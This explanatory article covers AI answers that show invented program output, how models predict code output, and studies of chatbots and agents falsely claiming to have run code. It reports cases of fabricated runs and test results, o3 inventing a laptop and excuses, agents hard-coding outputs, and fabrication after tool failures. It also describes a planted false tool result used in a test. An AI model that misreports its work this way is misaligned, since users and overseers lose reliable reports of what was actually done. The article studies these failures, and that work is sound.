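# Illustrative Computations and Claims of Having Run Code in AI Answers

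## Running code, predicting its output and inventing it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions by generating text a fragment at a time. When a user asks about programming or anything involving numbers, the answer often contains a program followed by lines presented as its output, such as a table of timings or a list of tests that passed. Sometimes a computer ran the program and printed those lines, but in other cases the model wrote them itself, as it wrote the surrounding text.

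An *execution*, or *run*, is a computer carrying out a program and producing its output. *Mock output* is text that looks like a program's output but that the model wrote without a run. Much mock output is harmless and helpful, like the sample output in a programming textbook. It misleads when an answer presents it as the result of a run, because the two can look identical even though real output deserves much more trust.

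### How a model runs a program

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, says "The model never runs anything on its own." Running a program takes a *harness*, the program around a model that carries out its requests and passes back the results. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which works on the user's computer. Some other tools run on the machines of the company that serves the model.

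Suppose a user wants to know which of two sorting functions is faster, and the model writes this script:

```python
import random, time

def insertion_sort(values):
    result = []
    for v in values:
        i = len(result)
        while i > 0 and result[i - 1] > v:
            i -= 1
        result.insert(i, v)
    return result

for n in (1000, 2000, 4000):
    data = [random.random() for _ in range(n)]
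    for sort in (insertion_sort, sorted):
        start = time.perf_counter()
        sort(data)
        print(n, sort.__name__, time.perf_counter() - start)
```

The script makes random lists of three lengths, sorts each list with both a hand-written insertion sort and Python's built-in function, and prints how long each sort took. When a code tool is available, the steps are as follows.

1. The harness sends the model the user's question, together with a list of the tools on offer and the inputs each one takes.
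2. The model writes a *tool call*, a structured request for outside software to do something, such as run code or fetch a page. Here the call names a code tool and gives it the script.
3. The harness reads the call and runs the script.
4. The harness adds a *tool result* to the conversation. This is what the software returned, and the software wrote it, not the model. In Anthropic's *Code execution tool* the result of a command holds the text the program printed, any error messages, and a return code, which is zero if the command succeeded.
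5. The harness sends the whole conversation, now longer, back to the model, which writes either another tool call or an answer to the user.

The *execution record* is the harness's log of every tool call and result in a session. Bolin shows that in Codex, each output includes the identifier of the call that produced it, so anyone with the log can match each output to its call.

In the last step, the model generates the answer the user reads, and nothing in the cycle forces that answer to agree with the tool result. In an example from an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, Claude computes the mean and standard deviation of the numbers from 1 to 10. The program prints a standard deviation of 2.8722813232690143, and Claude's answer gives it as approximately 2.87. That accurately reports the output, but Claude could have written a different number.

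A model that can run code does not always do so. According to Anthropic, Claude runs code for simulations, data analysis and non-trivial mathematics, but answers directly when the arithmetic is simple. A single answer can therefore include both figures calculated by code and figures the model produced without running any.

### The same text without a run

A model can imitate the cycle when given only a prompt that describes it. *Dummy Agent Library*, a lesson from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, demonstrates this. Its prompt tells a model that it has a weather tool and should write an "Action" (the tool call), then wait for an "Observation" (the tool result), but no harness is connected to run the call. When asked for the weather in London, the model writes a correct call, then invents a correctly formatted observation (partly cloudy, 12°C) and gives that as its final answer.

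The lesson's remedy is to stop the model's text just before the word "Observation", run the function, and paste in what it returns. In 2024, Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* similarly advised developers to stop the text at the end of the call so that the real result could be inserted. Current interfaces have a separate place in the conversation for tool results, which the harness fills. This keeps invented output out of the execution record, but the model can still include it in the answer.

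A chatbot can claim to have run code even outside an agent format. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025) studied logs from 2023 and 2024 of a chat service that had no tools. When one user asked to see the result of some code, the reply began "Sure! Here's the result of running the above code" and then gave plausible output.

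A number in an answer may come from a run, or it may be mock output, which is either predicted or invented. *Predicted output* is what the model derived by working out what the program would do. These predictions can be accurate for short programs. *Debugging code world models* (2026) reports that Code World Model, which Meta trained on step-by-step records of running Python programs, got 85.0% of outputs right on one standard test. *Invented output* is what the model made up to look plausible, without trying to work it out. A number may also come from a quoted source, such as a published benchmark, in which case the reader needs to know who measured it.

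Distinguishing predicted output from invented output after the fact usually requires a real run for comparison. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs for problems in atmospheric science, ran every program, and examined what the models had written alongside the code. One answer from Qwen-3.6-27B listed nine outputs and added, "These are the values. The code produces these." Its figures differed from those of the real run at the seventh digit. Running the same program again would not produce such a difference, so the researchers classed the statement as a prediction rather than an observation. A much cruder answer from ClimateGPT-70B included a printed session with a nonexistent grading module, which reported a value of 1,500,000. The model's own program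 returned the correct value, 0.000005.

Ran and colleagues confirmed only ten such records, all from smaller models. They searched the answers for telltale wording, so they could have missed cases without it.

### One table of timings, four presentations

Here are some timings for the sorting script, in milliseconds. They are made up. Nobody ran the script to get them.

| List length | Insertion sort | Built-in sort |
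|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.1 | 0.09 |
| 2,000 | 48.7 | 0.20 |
| 4,000 | 196.3 | 0.44 |

Now imagine the same six numbers in four different answers.

| Presentation | Words above the timings | Execution record |
|---|---|---|
| Real run | "I ran the script. These are the timings." | A call that runs the script, and a result with these six timings |
| Prediction | "I have not run this. From how the two methods work, I would expect roughly:" | No run |
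| Labelled example | "Example output, with made-up numbers, to show the format:" | No run |
| Fabricated result | "I ran the script. These are the timings." | No run |

A reader may infer from the real run that the script printed these figures on a particular machine at a particular time. Anthropic's code tool, for instance, uses a container with one processor and 5 GiB of memory, and a laptop would give different timings. A second run in the same container would also change the figures, since the script draws new random lists each time. The large gap between the two functions should remain on other machines.

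Even a real run proves only that the program printed the numbers, and a program can print numbers without measuring anything. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (2026) describes a method in model-written code that took the question's number, scrambled it with some arithmetic and returned the result as the answer. The method ran without errors, but it was detectable because it ran about a thousand times faster than any genuine attempt and gave no correct answers in a large sample. In *PRBench* (2026), agents reproducing physics papers sometimes ran into errors in their simulations and then filled the output files with hard-coded values or hand-fitted curves. A careful reader of the sorting answer would therefore look at the script as well as the log.

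The prediction supports different inferences, and the reader can check the reasoning without a computer. On a shuffled list of *n* values, insertion sort makes about *n*²/4 comparisons, or 250,000 for a list of 1,000, a million for 2,000 and four million for 4,000, so each doubling of the list should roughly quadruple the time. A good general-purpose sort needs about *n* log₂ *n* comparisons, or about 10,000, 22,000 and 48,000 for the same lists, so its time should slightly more than double. The built-in function should therefore be faster, by a margin that grows with the list. This reasoning can't produce the figure of 12.1 milliseconds, because that depends on how fast a particular machine makes comparisons. Readers can put some trust in the trend of predicted timings but none in the decimals, so an honest answer would probably give only "around 10 milliseconds".

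The labelled example shows the reader what the results will look like: three list lengths, two columns, and times in milliseconds. That is enough to write the code for a chart, or to notice that the comparison should include lists already in order. The made-up numbers are not evidence about which function is faster, even if they happen to favour the faster one.

A *fabricated result* is mock output presented, in words or by context, as the result of a run. The answer doesn't have to say "I ran"; a block headed "Output" directly beneath the code can imply it. The reader then draws the conclusions a real run would support, but has no grounds for them. This is true even if the output happens to be correct, because the user asked for a measurement and nobody made one. In the table above, the real run and the fabricated result open with identical sentences, so the reader can tell them apart only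 by checking the execution record.

An answer can also misreport work without displaying any output. An *overclaim* is a report of work that, according to the execution record, never happened. "I checked that both functions return the same order on a thousand random lists" is an overclaim if the record contains no such check. For some claims, the state of the world is better evidence than the record. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked". Checking the airline's database for a reservation settles whether that claim is true.

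### What illustration is good for, and what confusion costs

Answers can still include mock output. Pseudo-code, which describes a program's steps in near-ordinary language, lets a reader follow a method without the details of a particular programming language. Models can use it too. *DuET* (2026) has a model reason through pseudo-code to predict what a test should return. This avoids bugs in the written code, but the model can still make a reasoning mistake, so the method combines its predictions with the results of real runs.

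Software documentation routinely uses placeholders. OpenAI's *Function calling* teaches the tool-call cycle with a horoscope function that always returns the same prediction, an encounter with a baby otter. Another of its sample functions returns the status "sent" for an email, and the comment above it reads, "The email fixture prints its inputs and does not send a message." A developer can learn the whole pattern from that code without having an email account or thinking that a message was sent. Made-up data is also useful for planning. Someone designing an experiment can notice a missing column in an invented results table and fix the design before running any computation.

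Invented output is still useful in all of these ways when it is labelled as invented. A learner gets as much from the sorting table labelled "made-up numbers" as from the same table labelled "I ran the script", and the false label only gives the learner a reason to stop checking.

That reason is strong because people already tend to trust what a computer displays. O'Brien and colleagues cite research on spreadsheet users, who were far more likely to accept a wrong computed value than to reject a right one, and who grew more confident just from seeing the sheet produce values. They add that a programmer who expects an assistant to execute tests may likewise accept its code more readily. In the sorting example, a user who reads that both functions agreed on a thousand lists has little reason to try even one. If the hand-written sort has a bug, it goes into the software of a user who believes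 the sort passed tests that were never run.

*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) found the same thing happening with invented software packages. A user asked the model MiniMax-M3 how to clean up untrusted web text with a package that does not exist. The model supplied an installation command and described the package as Microsoft's, which gives a developer less reason to look it up in the public registry. If an attacker had registered the package's name, anyone who ran the command would install the attacker's code in the part of the program meant to keep out hostile input.

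## How well models predict what a program would output

Models have quickly become better at working out what a program would output without running it. With time to reason, the strongest models now get most short programs right, but they do worse on long ones. They can't predict some kinds of output at all, because the code doesn't determine them.

### Tracing a program in text

A model can predict a program's output by going through the code line by line and noting the value of each variable. For example, given the list [3, 1, 2], the insertion sort in the script above takes each value in turn, moves left past any larger values it has already placed, and inserts the new value there.

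| Value taken | Comparisons | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None, since the list is empty | [3] |
| 1 | 3 is larger, so move left | [1, 3] |
| 2 | 3 is larger, so move left; 1 is smaller, so stop | [1, 2, 3] |

Writing down the steps helps a language model predict the output, because it generates each fragment from the text before it. The lists in the right-hand column serve as its memory, so it needs only the row above to place the 2.

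A model may also skip the tracing and write [1, 2, 3] straight away if it recognises the function as a sort. This shortcut works on a list of any length, but it fails if the code has a bug. If the programmer had typed "<" instead of ">" when comparing values, the function would sort in descending order, and only a model that traced the code would predict the output correctly.

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of this skill that many later researchers adopted. It has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with an input and the output from a real run. GPT-4, the best model at the time, got 63% of the outputs right when it answered directly and 81% when it reasoned step by step first. One function it got wrong removes any letters "a" from the end of a text, then any letters "e". Given "xxxxaaee", GPT-4 answered "xxxx". The correct output is "xxxxaa", because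 the text ends in "e" and the first step therefore removes nothing. GPT-4's answer would be correct if the two steps ran in the opposite order.

### Training on recorded runs

Most code that models learn from comes without any record of what it does when it runs. In *CWM* (2025), Meta's FAIR CodeGen team created such records by tracing more than 120 million Python functions and saving the local variables at each line. Each record became a text that alternates between a line of code and the variables after it, and the Code World Model (CWM) learned to continue these texts.

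In a smaller trial model, these recordings raised the CRUXEval output score from 44.6% to 73.9%. They made almost no difference to how often the model fixed bugs in real software projects (18.6% before, 18.4% after), so predicting what code does and repairing it seem to be partly separate skills. The finished model scored 66.6% when it answered directly, 87.7% when it wrote out a full trace, and 94.3% when it reasoned in ordinary language, which took more than twice as much text as the trace.

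In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) trained models to jump to a chosen line of a program and give the values of the variables there, as a debugger does. Their larger model predicted the next state correctly more than 90% of the time for the main kinds of jump.

Mock output usually accompanies code that the model has just written, so the model's accuracy on its own programs matters most. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (Maimon, Yoran and colleagues, 2026) tested this on solutions to programming contest problems. Meta's released CWM correctly predicted 57.7% of outputs on one set of problems and 68.6% on another. A version trained for the paper to both write solutions and predict outputs reached 80.2% and 86.5% on its own solutions.

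They then had the model write a program, predict what the program would print for the sample tests, and revise the code if the prediction looked wrong. With this feedback, it solved 63.2% of the first set, compared with 65.3% with feedback from real runs. Predictions this good are useful inside a model's reasoning, where they can replace many runs. Their main weakness was heavy arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers or computing logarithms.

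### The newest results

By October 2026, simple exercises had become too easy for the strongest models. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (2026), a study of beginners' code-tracing questions, reports that Claude models and GPT-5.6 solved its whole question bank with very few mistakes.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) describes a harder test, with 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly contest solutions. The models had no tools. Each program came with one input that leads to a short run and another that leads to a long one. In one case, the short input takes a loop through 5 rounds and the long input takes it through 1,002. Models also had to give the values of certain variables at two points in the long run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best:

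| What the model had to predict | With high reasoning | With minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final output, short run | 93.0% | 46.2% |
| Final output, long run | 77.0% | 32.9% |
| Variables partway through a loop | 65.5% | 7.8% |
| Variables just after the loop | 63.5% | 12.6% |

Models predict a program's output far more accurately when they reason first, so mock output in a quick answer deserves much less trust than the same model's output after long reasoning. Accuracy also depends heavily on the program. On 30 inputs to a single routine from NetworkX, a widely used library for analysing networks, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 of 120 questions correctly, and the other models got none right.

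Long logs are even harder to predict. In *CodeAlchemy*, Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026) had models predict the progress logs that programs print, which were up to 300 lines long. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, reproduced only 5.6% of them exactly. The test was severe because the researchers had picked the tasks that smaller models did worst on, and a prediction with a single wrong character didn't count as exact.

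### How errors accumulate

A simple calculation suggests why long runs are hard to predict. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, errors at different steps are independent, and the model never recovers from a mistake. The chance of getting all *t* steps right is then *p*^*t*. With *p* = 0.99 and *t* = 200, that is about 13%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the formula to find how many steps a model can complete with a given chance of success *s*, which is ln *s* / ln *p*, where *p* is the accuracy per step. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a perfect trace falls to one half after about 69 steps. At 99.9%, that takes about 693 steps, ten times as many, and a 200-step trace comes out fully right 82% of the time.

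Real errors aren't independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. CWM got about 97% of states right on CRUXEval, where its traces averaged roughly 20 steps. If its errors were independent, only about half of its traces would be perfect, yet 88% of its final outputs were correct. This is probably because errors cluster in some traces. If 12% of the traces have a quarter of their states wrong and the other traces are perfect, the average is still 97%.

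*Debugging code world models* shows how such clusters arise. CWM had to track five variables through up to 128 lines of code, each of which shuffled their values. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines, typically because it wrote down a line that did not come next in the program, which made every later state wrong. When the experimenter supplied the correct line at each step, CWM still got 90% of the final states right after 128 lines, which implies that it updated the variables correctly about 99.9% of the time.

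Mistakes can also lead to further mistakes. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and planted wrong totals earlier in the conversation. Models got later steps wrong more often when the history contained more errors, even though the steps were no harder. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect. GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single answer.

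Accuracy also depends on the type of data. In *Debugging code world models*, CWM made no mistakes on chains of five operations on numbers, lists and other non-text data. On text, it got 95.3% of single operations right. If errors were independent, it would have got 79% of five-operation chains right, but it got only 25%. The proposed explanation is that models read text in chunks of several characters, and the same characters can fall into different chunks when their neighbours change, so each operation can make the next one harder.

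Longer runs give a model more chances to make an error, but a model that recognises an algorithm or finds a formula can skip the steps. In the Python programs of *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, each doubling of a run's length raised the odds of an error by only about 5%, after adjustment for the type of question, the model and the amount of data in memory, and the uncertainty range included no increase. If every step carried the same independent risk, the odds would at least double. Different programs have steps of different difficulty, which may hide part of the effect. When the program stayed the same and only the input changed, 528 answers went from right on the shorter run to wrong on the longer one, and 147 went from wrong to right. Length therefore matters, but a model's accuracy on a particular program can't be calculated by assuming the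 same independent risk at every step.

### What the code does not determine

All these scores come from programs whose output depends only on the code and the input. Gu and colleagues excluded functions that use randomness, import other software or have effects outside the program. Gupta and colleagues filtered out tasks that depend on chance, runtime conditions or anything outside the program. Ordinary programs often depend on all three.

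| Output | What a model can work out | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Which method should be faster, and how times grow | The number of milliseconds |
| Unseeded random draws | Their range and likely average | The values drawn |
| Contents of an unseen file | What the code will do with each row | The rows, or a total computed from them |
| Network response | Its expected format | The data returned |
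| State of a machine | Which command would reveal it | Free disk space or installed versions |

Python's standard random function shows why a model has to invent any precise value in the right-hand column. The function picks one of 2^53 (about nine quadrillion) equally likely numbers between 0 and 1, and nothing in the code or the conversation indicates which. No reasoning could lead a model to the right number, so writing 0.4713 is not a reasoning error.

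A model can still predict the average of many draws. A simulation that averages a million of them will almost certainly print a value within 0.001 of 0.5, so "about 0.500" is a sound prediction. If the model writes 0.500217, it has invented the last three digits.

A seed is a starting number that determines every draw in the sequence. Working out the draws in text still takes a lot of exact arithmetic, and Gupta and colleagues removed such tasks as well.

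Sometimes a user can supply the missing facts. The Chinese developer Qwen trained the models in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) to predict what a terminal or website would return, so that AI agents could practise in simulated environments. A sample prompt gives the model the operating system, installed software and free disk space (41 GB), so questions about these have definite answers. The prompt also includes a sample download at 8.53 MiB per second. The machine's specifications don't determine download speed, so the model has to make one up when it simulates another download. This is harmless in a simulation because nobody needs the speed of a real connection.

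### ChatGPT as a Linux terminal

People were openly asking for this kind of output within days of ChatGPT's release. In December 2022 Jonas Degrave, a researcher at DeepMind, told ChatGPT to act as a Linux terminal, a window where a user types commands and reads the output. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is now pretending to be a Linux machine*, ChatGPT gave the correct answer to a simple calculation in Python. Willison (2022), who shared the demonstration on his blog, noted that by the end ChatGPT was making up responses to network requests that Degrave had addressed to an imagined copy of ChatGPT.

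A model could work out the calculation's answer from the code, but it had to make up the network replies. Both appeared in the same terminal format. Degrave knew all the output was mock because he had asked for it, but someone who saw only a screenshot of the replies could easily have mistaken them for a real session.

### Why a correct prediction is still not a run

ChatGPT's answer to the calculation was correct, although no computer had run the code. Correct output therefore doesn't show that code was run, and users often care about that because they want to test the code.

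If a model is wrong about the order in which a function removes letters, it may write a program based on that mistake and then predict the output based on the same mistake. The prediction will match what the user wanted, and the bug will stay hidden. Running the program would expose the bug, because Python executes the code as written. Maimon and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models often miss flaws in their own programs, although the training in their study made predictions much more reliable.

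If a model predicts a program's output and claims to have run the program, the result is therefore fabricated even when the prediction is correct. Readers take the output as a check on the model's understanding, but it came from that same understanding. The false claim also hides the risk of error from them. At the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning, about one in 14 such predictions would be wrong for the short runs and nearly one in four for the long ones.

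## Invented output in chat, and what users make of it

A chat service without tools doesn't run code, so any claim there to have run some is false, and proving this doesn't require an execution record. O'Brien and colleagues studied what people ask for and what they get on such a service, using logs from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations that anonymous users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a free website between April 2023 and May 2024. The website's published code shows that it sent the model only the conversation and a few settings. The model could not run programs, open web pages or read files, and it could reply only in text.

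### Requests the service could not fulfil

The researchers began with 11,429 English-language conversations that contained Python code. They used language models to flag requests that assumed an ability the service lacked, and at least one researcher then read each flagged conversation. After they removed duplicates and conversations partly in other languages, 754 remained, and in 450 of these the user had made at least one such request.

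In 84 conversations, the user asked the model to run code or to supply the literal output of a run. A typical request was "can you run the above code and test if it works". The count excludes requests to trace a program by hand, which a model can do, and conversations where the user seemed content with a program instead.

| What the user asked for | Conversations | Share with an explicit refusal | Users who asked again in another conversation |
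|---|---|---|---|
| Read a web page or other online source | 221 | 25.3% | 26 of 144 |
| Work out a calculation | 85 | 25.9% | 7 of 77 |
| Run code | 84 | 35.7% | 7 of 70 |
| Produce an image, plot, sound or video | 62 | 62.9% | 0 of 62 |

The table omits rarer requests, such as asking the model to recall an earlier chat, and a few conversations belong in two rows.

### From refusal to fabrication

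The replies ranged from plain refusal to pretence, and a single conversation could include several kinds.

| Kind of reply | Example from the logs |
|---|---|
| Refusal | A user asked whether the model had called a function, and it answered that it could not run the code |
| Answer with a warning | The model wrote a program to extract data from a page it had not seen, and added that some details would depend on the page |
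| A different task | A user asked for 56^79 times 9206, and the model wrote a Python script |
| Fabricated compliance | A user asked the model to test its code if it could, and it said it had tested the code on another website |
| Answer with no mention of method | The model gave the result of a calculation without saying how it got there |

Models sometimes refused at first, then complied when the user insisted. One user kept asking for the contents of a log file whose location was only a placeholder in the model's own sample code. The model first explained this correctly, but after more requests it invented the contents of a log file, a script to read it, and the script's output. In another reply, the model said it could not execute code in real time but falsely claimed it could "run a simulation of the code in my environment."

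Of the 84 conversations with a request to run code, 30 contained an explicit correction, but the rest were not all fabrications. O'Brien and colleagues counted corrections by searching the model's replies for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I don't have access to", which misses gentler admissions and can pick up a refusal from elsewhere in the conversation. The study therefore shows that models fabricated results in ordinary use, but not how often.

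Refusals were most common for images, perhaps because a text-only model has little chance of faking one, though it sometimes tried. In reply to what looked like a homework question, the model wrote a program and linked to a "screenshot" of the program's output, but the link led to no image. The counting rules also raised the refusal rates for images, calculations and code, because they excluded users who were happy to receive a program instead.

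### Output that gives itself away, and output that does not

One user listed eleven numbers and asked which of them add up to 389. The model wrote a script to try every combination, then a block headed "Output" that gave two solutions, 30 + 105 + 248 + 6 and 248 + 101 + 26 + 14. Both add up to 389, but 6 and 14 were not on the user's list.

A script that only combines numbers from a list cannot print a number that isn't on the list, so this output did not come from a working run. In both solutions the false number comes last and is exactly the amount needed to bring the other three to the target sum, which suggests that the model chose three real numbers and then made up a fourth. A user who checked only the addition would have found nothing wrong. A computer could easily have done a real search, since eleven numbers have only 2,047 possible combinations.

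The user had asked only for an answer, and the researchers classified the case under calculations. Fabricated results can therefore appear even when the user hasn't asked for code.

Another user caught a wrong figure by running the model's code. The model had given 7,155,072 as the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in a neural network and supplied a script to count them. The script printed 6,565,536. When the user asked about the difference, the model replied that "Manual calculations are prone to human error".

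Users can't tell from a random number alone whether the model made it up. In a chess-like game, a user told the model to call a random function to choose a rook's moves, and it replied, "The random function returned the number 3". Any number from 1 to 8 would have been equally plausible. Several turns later, the user grew suspicious and asked whether the model had really called anything. It replied that its numbers were "purely hypothetical examples". But elsewhere in the logs the model claimed abilities it did not have, so users can't rely on asking it.

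### Which requests people repeat

O'Brien and colleagues also looked at whether people made the same kind of impossible request in more than one conversation. They treated each internet address as one user, although people can share an address and one person can have several. Users repeated requests to read web pages most often, and the 26 who did so accounted for nearly half of all conversations with such a request. Nobody asked for an image in more than one conversation. These differences between kinds of request remained after the researchers allowed for how much each user chatted.

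People seem to learn from failures they can see. A user who asks for a picture and gets none finds out at once that the service can't draw, but one who asks for a summary of a web page and gets an invented one may not notice, and so may ask for another. Similarly, someone who pastes in a few lines of beginners' Python may get the right output every time and never discover that the code didn't run.

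The researchers point out that the logs also fit another explanation. People whose requests visibly failed may have left for another service, while those who received convincing invented output had a reason to come back. The evidence for code in particular is thin, since only seven users asked again.

The logs don't show what users believed. A user who asks a chatbot to run code may be testing it, or may have pasted in a homework question without thinking about who would run the code. Of the 84 conversations with a request to run code, 18 looked as if they might contain coursework or a tutorial. The models are now old, and many current assistants can run code, so the same request would often be reasonable today.

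### The laptop that o3 did not have

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported more elaborate fabrications by a much stronger model. In *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model*, Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested a version of OpenAI's o3 that had no code tool. Their main finding, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, was that o3 "frequently fabricates actions it took to fulfill user requests" and justifies the fabrications at length when the user objects.

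Transluce gathered more than a thousand conversations, some led by people and others by AI agents built to search for unusual behaviour. In 71 of them, o3 claimed to have run code on a computer of its own. In one, it said it had used a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. Transluce also counted 352 cases in which o3 gave detailed justifications for code it had supposedly run. Ordinary users probably met such claims less often, because the investigators were looking for them.

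In one conversation, a user asked for a random prime number. o3 supplied a number and said that it had tested it with a program, but the number was divisible by 3. Any working test would have rejected it, so the answer itself showed that the claim was false, as with the 6 and the 14 in the WildChat example. When the user pointed this out, o3 said that it had miscopied the number and could not recover the real prime because it had already closed the Python session.

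Transluce suggests that such excuses arise partly from how OpenAI served these models. Before each answer, o3 writes private reasoning, which the system drops before the next turn. If o3 guessed the prime, its reasoning might have shown that. But when the user asks where the number came from, the only record left is o3's statement that a program tested it. The model can then admit that it doesn't know or make up a story that fits the statement. Training that rewards only the final answer may make the admission less likely.

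Dropped reasoning can explain the excuses but not the first false claim, which o3 made while its reasoning was still available. Halstead and Westover describe similar behaviour within a single turn by o3-mini, a smaller model. Their prompt asked for the result of some code and insisted that the model carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They report that when a request is beyond a reasoning model's abilities, its reasoning often reveals deliberate deception. If so, some false claims are more than failures of memory, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always show how it reached its answer.

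The released version of OpenAI's o3 can run Python, which makes a false claim of having run code harder to spot, because the same claim may be true in another conversation. In the model's system card, a public report on safety tests, OpenAI reports that o3 made up facts 33% of the time on questions about people, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. OpenAI attributes this to o3 making more claims overall, both right and wrong. The card gives no figure for how often o3 falsely claimed to have run code.

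### What people believe and what they check

Many people think chatbots work in a way that would make invented output unlikely. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), on Punya Mishra's blog, describes a survey of what people think an AI system does when it answers a question. Of the respondents, 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script, and only 28% chose the correct answer, that it predicts which words should come next. Someone who thinks answers come from a database has no obvious reason to wonder whether a table of timings came from running code.

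Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser. Many believed that the same question would get the same answer later, as long as the assistant's sources hadn't changed. People who believe this are unlikely to repeat a question, though doing so is one of the easiest ways to expose made-up numbers. Participants also trusted answers more when they came with citations, which they felt no need to check. A block of program output might reassure readers in the same way, but the study did not test that.

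Running the code is a better check, and many people do it. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 accounts in which researchers described using an AI tool for a programming task and deciding whether the result was acceptable. Researchers mentioned running the code in 52.8% of the accounts, automated tests in only 3%, and review by another person in 2%. The true share who ran the code is probably higher, because the study counted only what people wrote. Someone who reported looking at a plot, for example, must have run the code that drew it.

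Running the code replaces the model's output with real output, so it protects these researchers against a false table of results. It protects them less against a false claim such as "I tested this on a thousand lists", because the program may work on the one input the researcher tries and fail on others. The tests that were never run were supposed to find those failures. The researchers' confidence in their own checking was also not reliably linked to the checks they reported. Those who trusted the tool more, or felt more able to manage without it, tended to be more confident in their checking. Less experienced programmers rated the tool above themselves.

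People seem much more likely to run code when it is convenient. In *Look Before You Prompt, and After* (2026), participants wrote software tutorials with the help of AI. Of the 14 who produced tutorials containing code with their usual tools, ten never tried to run it. When the experimenters provided an editor with a built-in way to run code, 15 of 16 participants used it. A tutorial whose code nobody ran can pass invented output on to its readers.

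It is less clear that distrust makes people check more. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) compared users' trust in chatbots with how often they said they verified the answers, and found almost no linear correlation (0.01). The sample was too small to rule out a weak link, and the data were self-reported. Still, the result suggests that a general warning not to trust chatbots might not lead people to check much more. When people don't check, they can easily accept errors. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports a series of experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania, in which participants could consult ChatGPT. More than half did, and they tended to accept even its wrong answers.

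### The experiment nobody has published

No published experiment appears to test directly whether readers take unlabelled mock output for the result of a run. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) comes closest, though it concerns explanations. It showed people AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems and paid a bonus each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right; half the answers were wrong. The participants were high-school graduates who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, much like a reader who can follow a program but can't run it.

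Each group of 25 people saw different text alongside the answers. The last column below shows the share of wrong answers accepted, calculated from the accuracy figures in the paper.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

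Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The figures support this for correct answers, whose acceptance rose by about 15 percentage points. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by only two to five points, which could easily be chance with roughly 100 judgments behind each percentage. The experiment does show that supporting text gave little protection against wrong answers, since people who read the model's reasoning still accepted more than half of them. Fabricated output could be more persuasive than an argument because it looks like evidence from outside the model, or less persuasive because it offers no reasons, but this experiment can't show which.

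One set of experiments compared a claim presented as a tool result with the same kind of claim in ordinary text, but the reader was a model. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) planted a false code in a made-up assignment task for Claude Opus 5. The model adopted the code in at least 12 more of 24 trials when it arrived as a tool result than when it appeared as an earlier statement by the assistant. The earlier statement had no detectable effect, though the sample was too small to rule one out. The interface marks tool results for Claude, while a person reading a chat often has only the look of the text to go by.

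O'Brien (2025), in *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, found that some scientists had wrong ideas about how models produce their answers. She proposed showing programmers the same code, telling some that it came from a colleague and others that it came from a model, to see whether they examine it equally closely. This design would not be hard to adapt to mock output. All participants would see the same program and figures, with either a label, no label, or a claim that the program had been run. They would then say whether they thought a computer had produced the figures and whether they would run the program themselves.

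## Why agents with tools report results no tool returned

A model with working tools rarely invents their results. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 questions that each required a tool. Every tool returned a usable value, chosen to differ from what the model probably remembered. Models that added invented details after calling the tool did so on only 0.13% to 2.42% of the questions.

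Agents invent results much more often when the real result is missing. This can happen when a tool fails without reporting an error, the harness ends the turn before running the call, an obstacle blocks the task, or the tool doesn't exist.

### When a tool fails without an error

Suppose a user asks for an account balance, and the tool returns the status "ok" but gives the balance as "#Zx!!". An honest agent would tell the user that the account service returned an unreadable value.

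For *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 questions of this kind about fictional banks, warehouses, hospitals and other organisations. Their harness forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool that always returned the same unusable result, so retrying could not help. A larger Gemini model then labelled a response dishonest if it presented a value without a warning, or if it declined to answer but gave a false reason, such as a privacy rule that did not exist.

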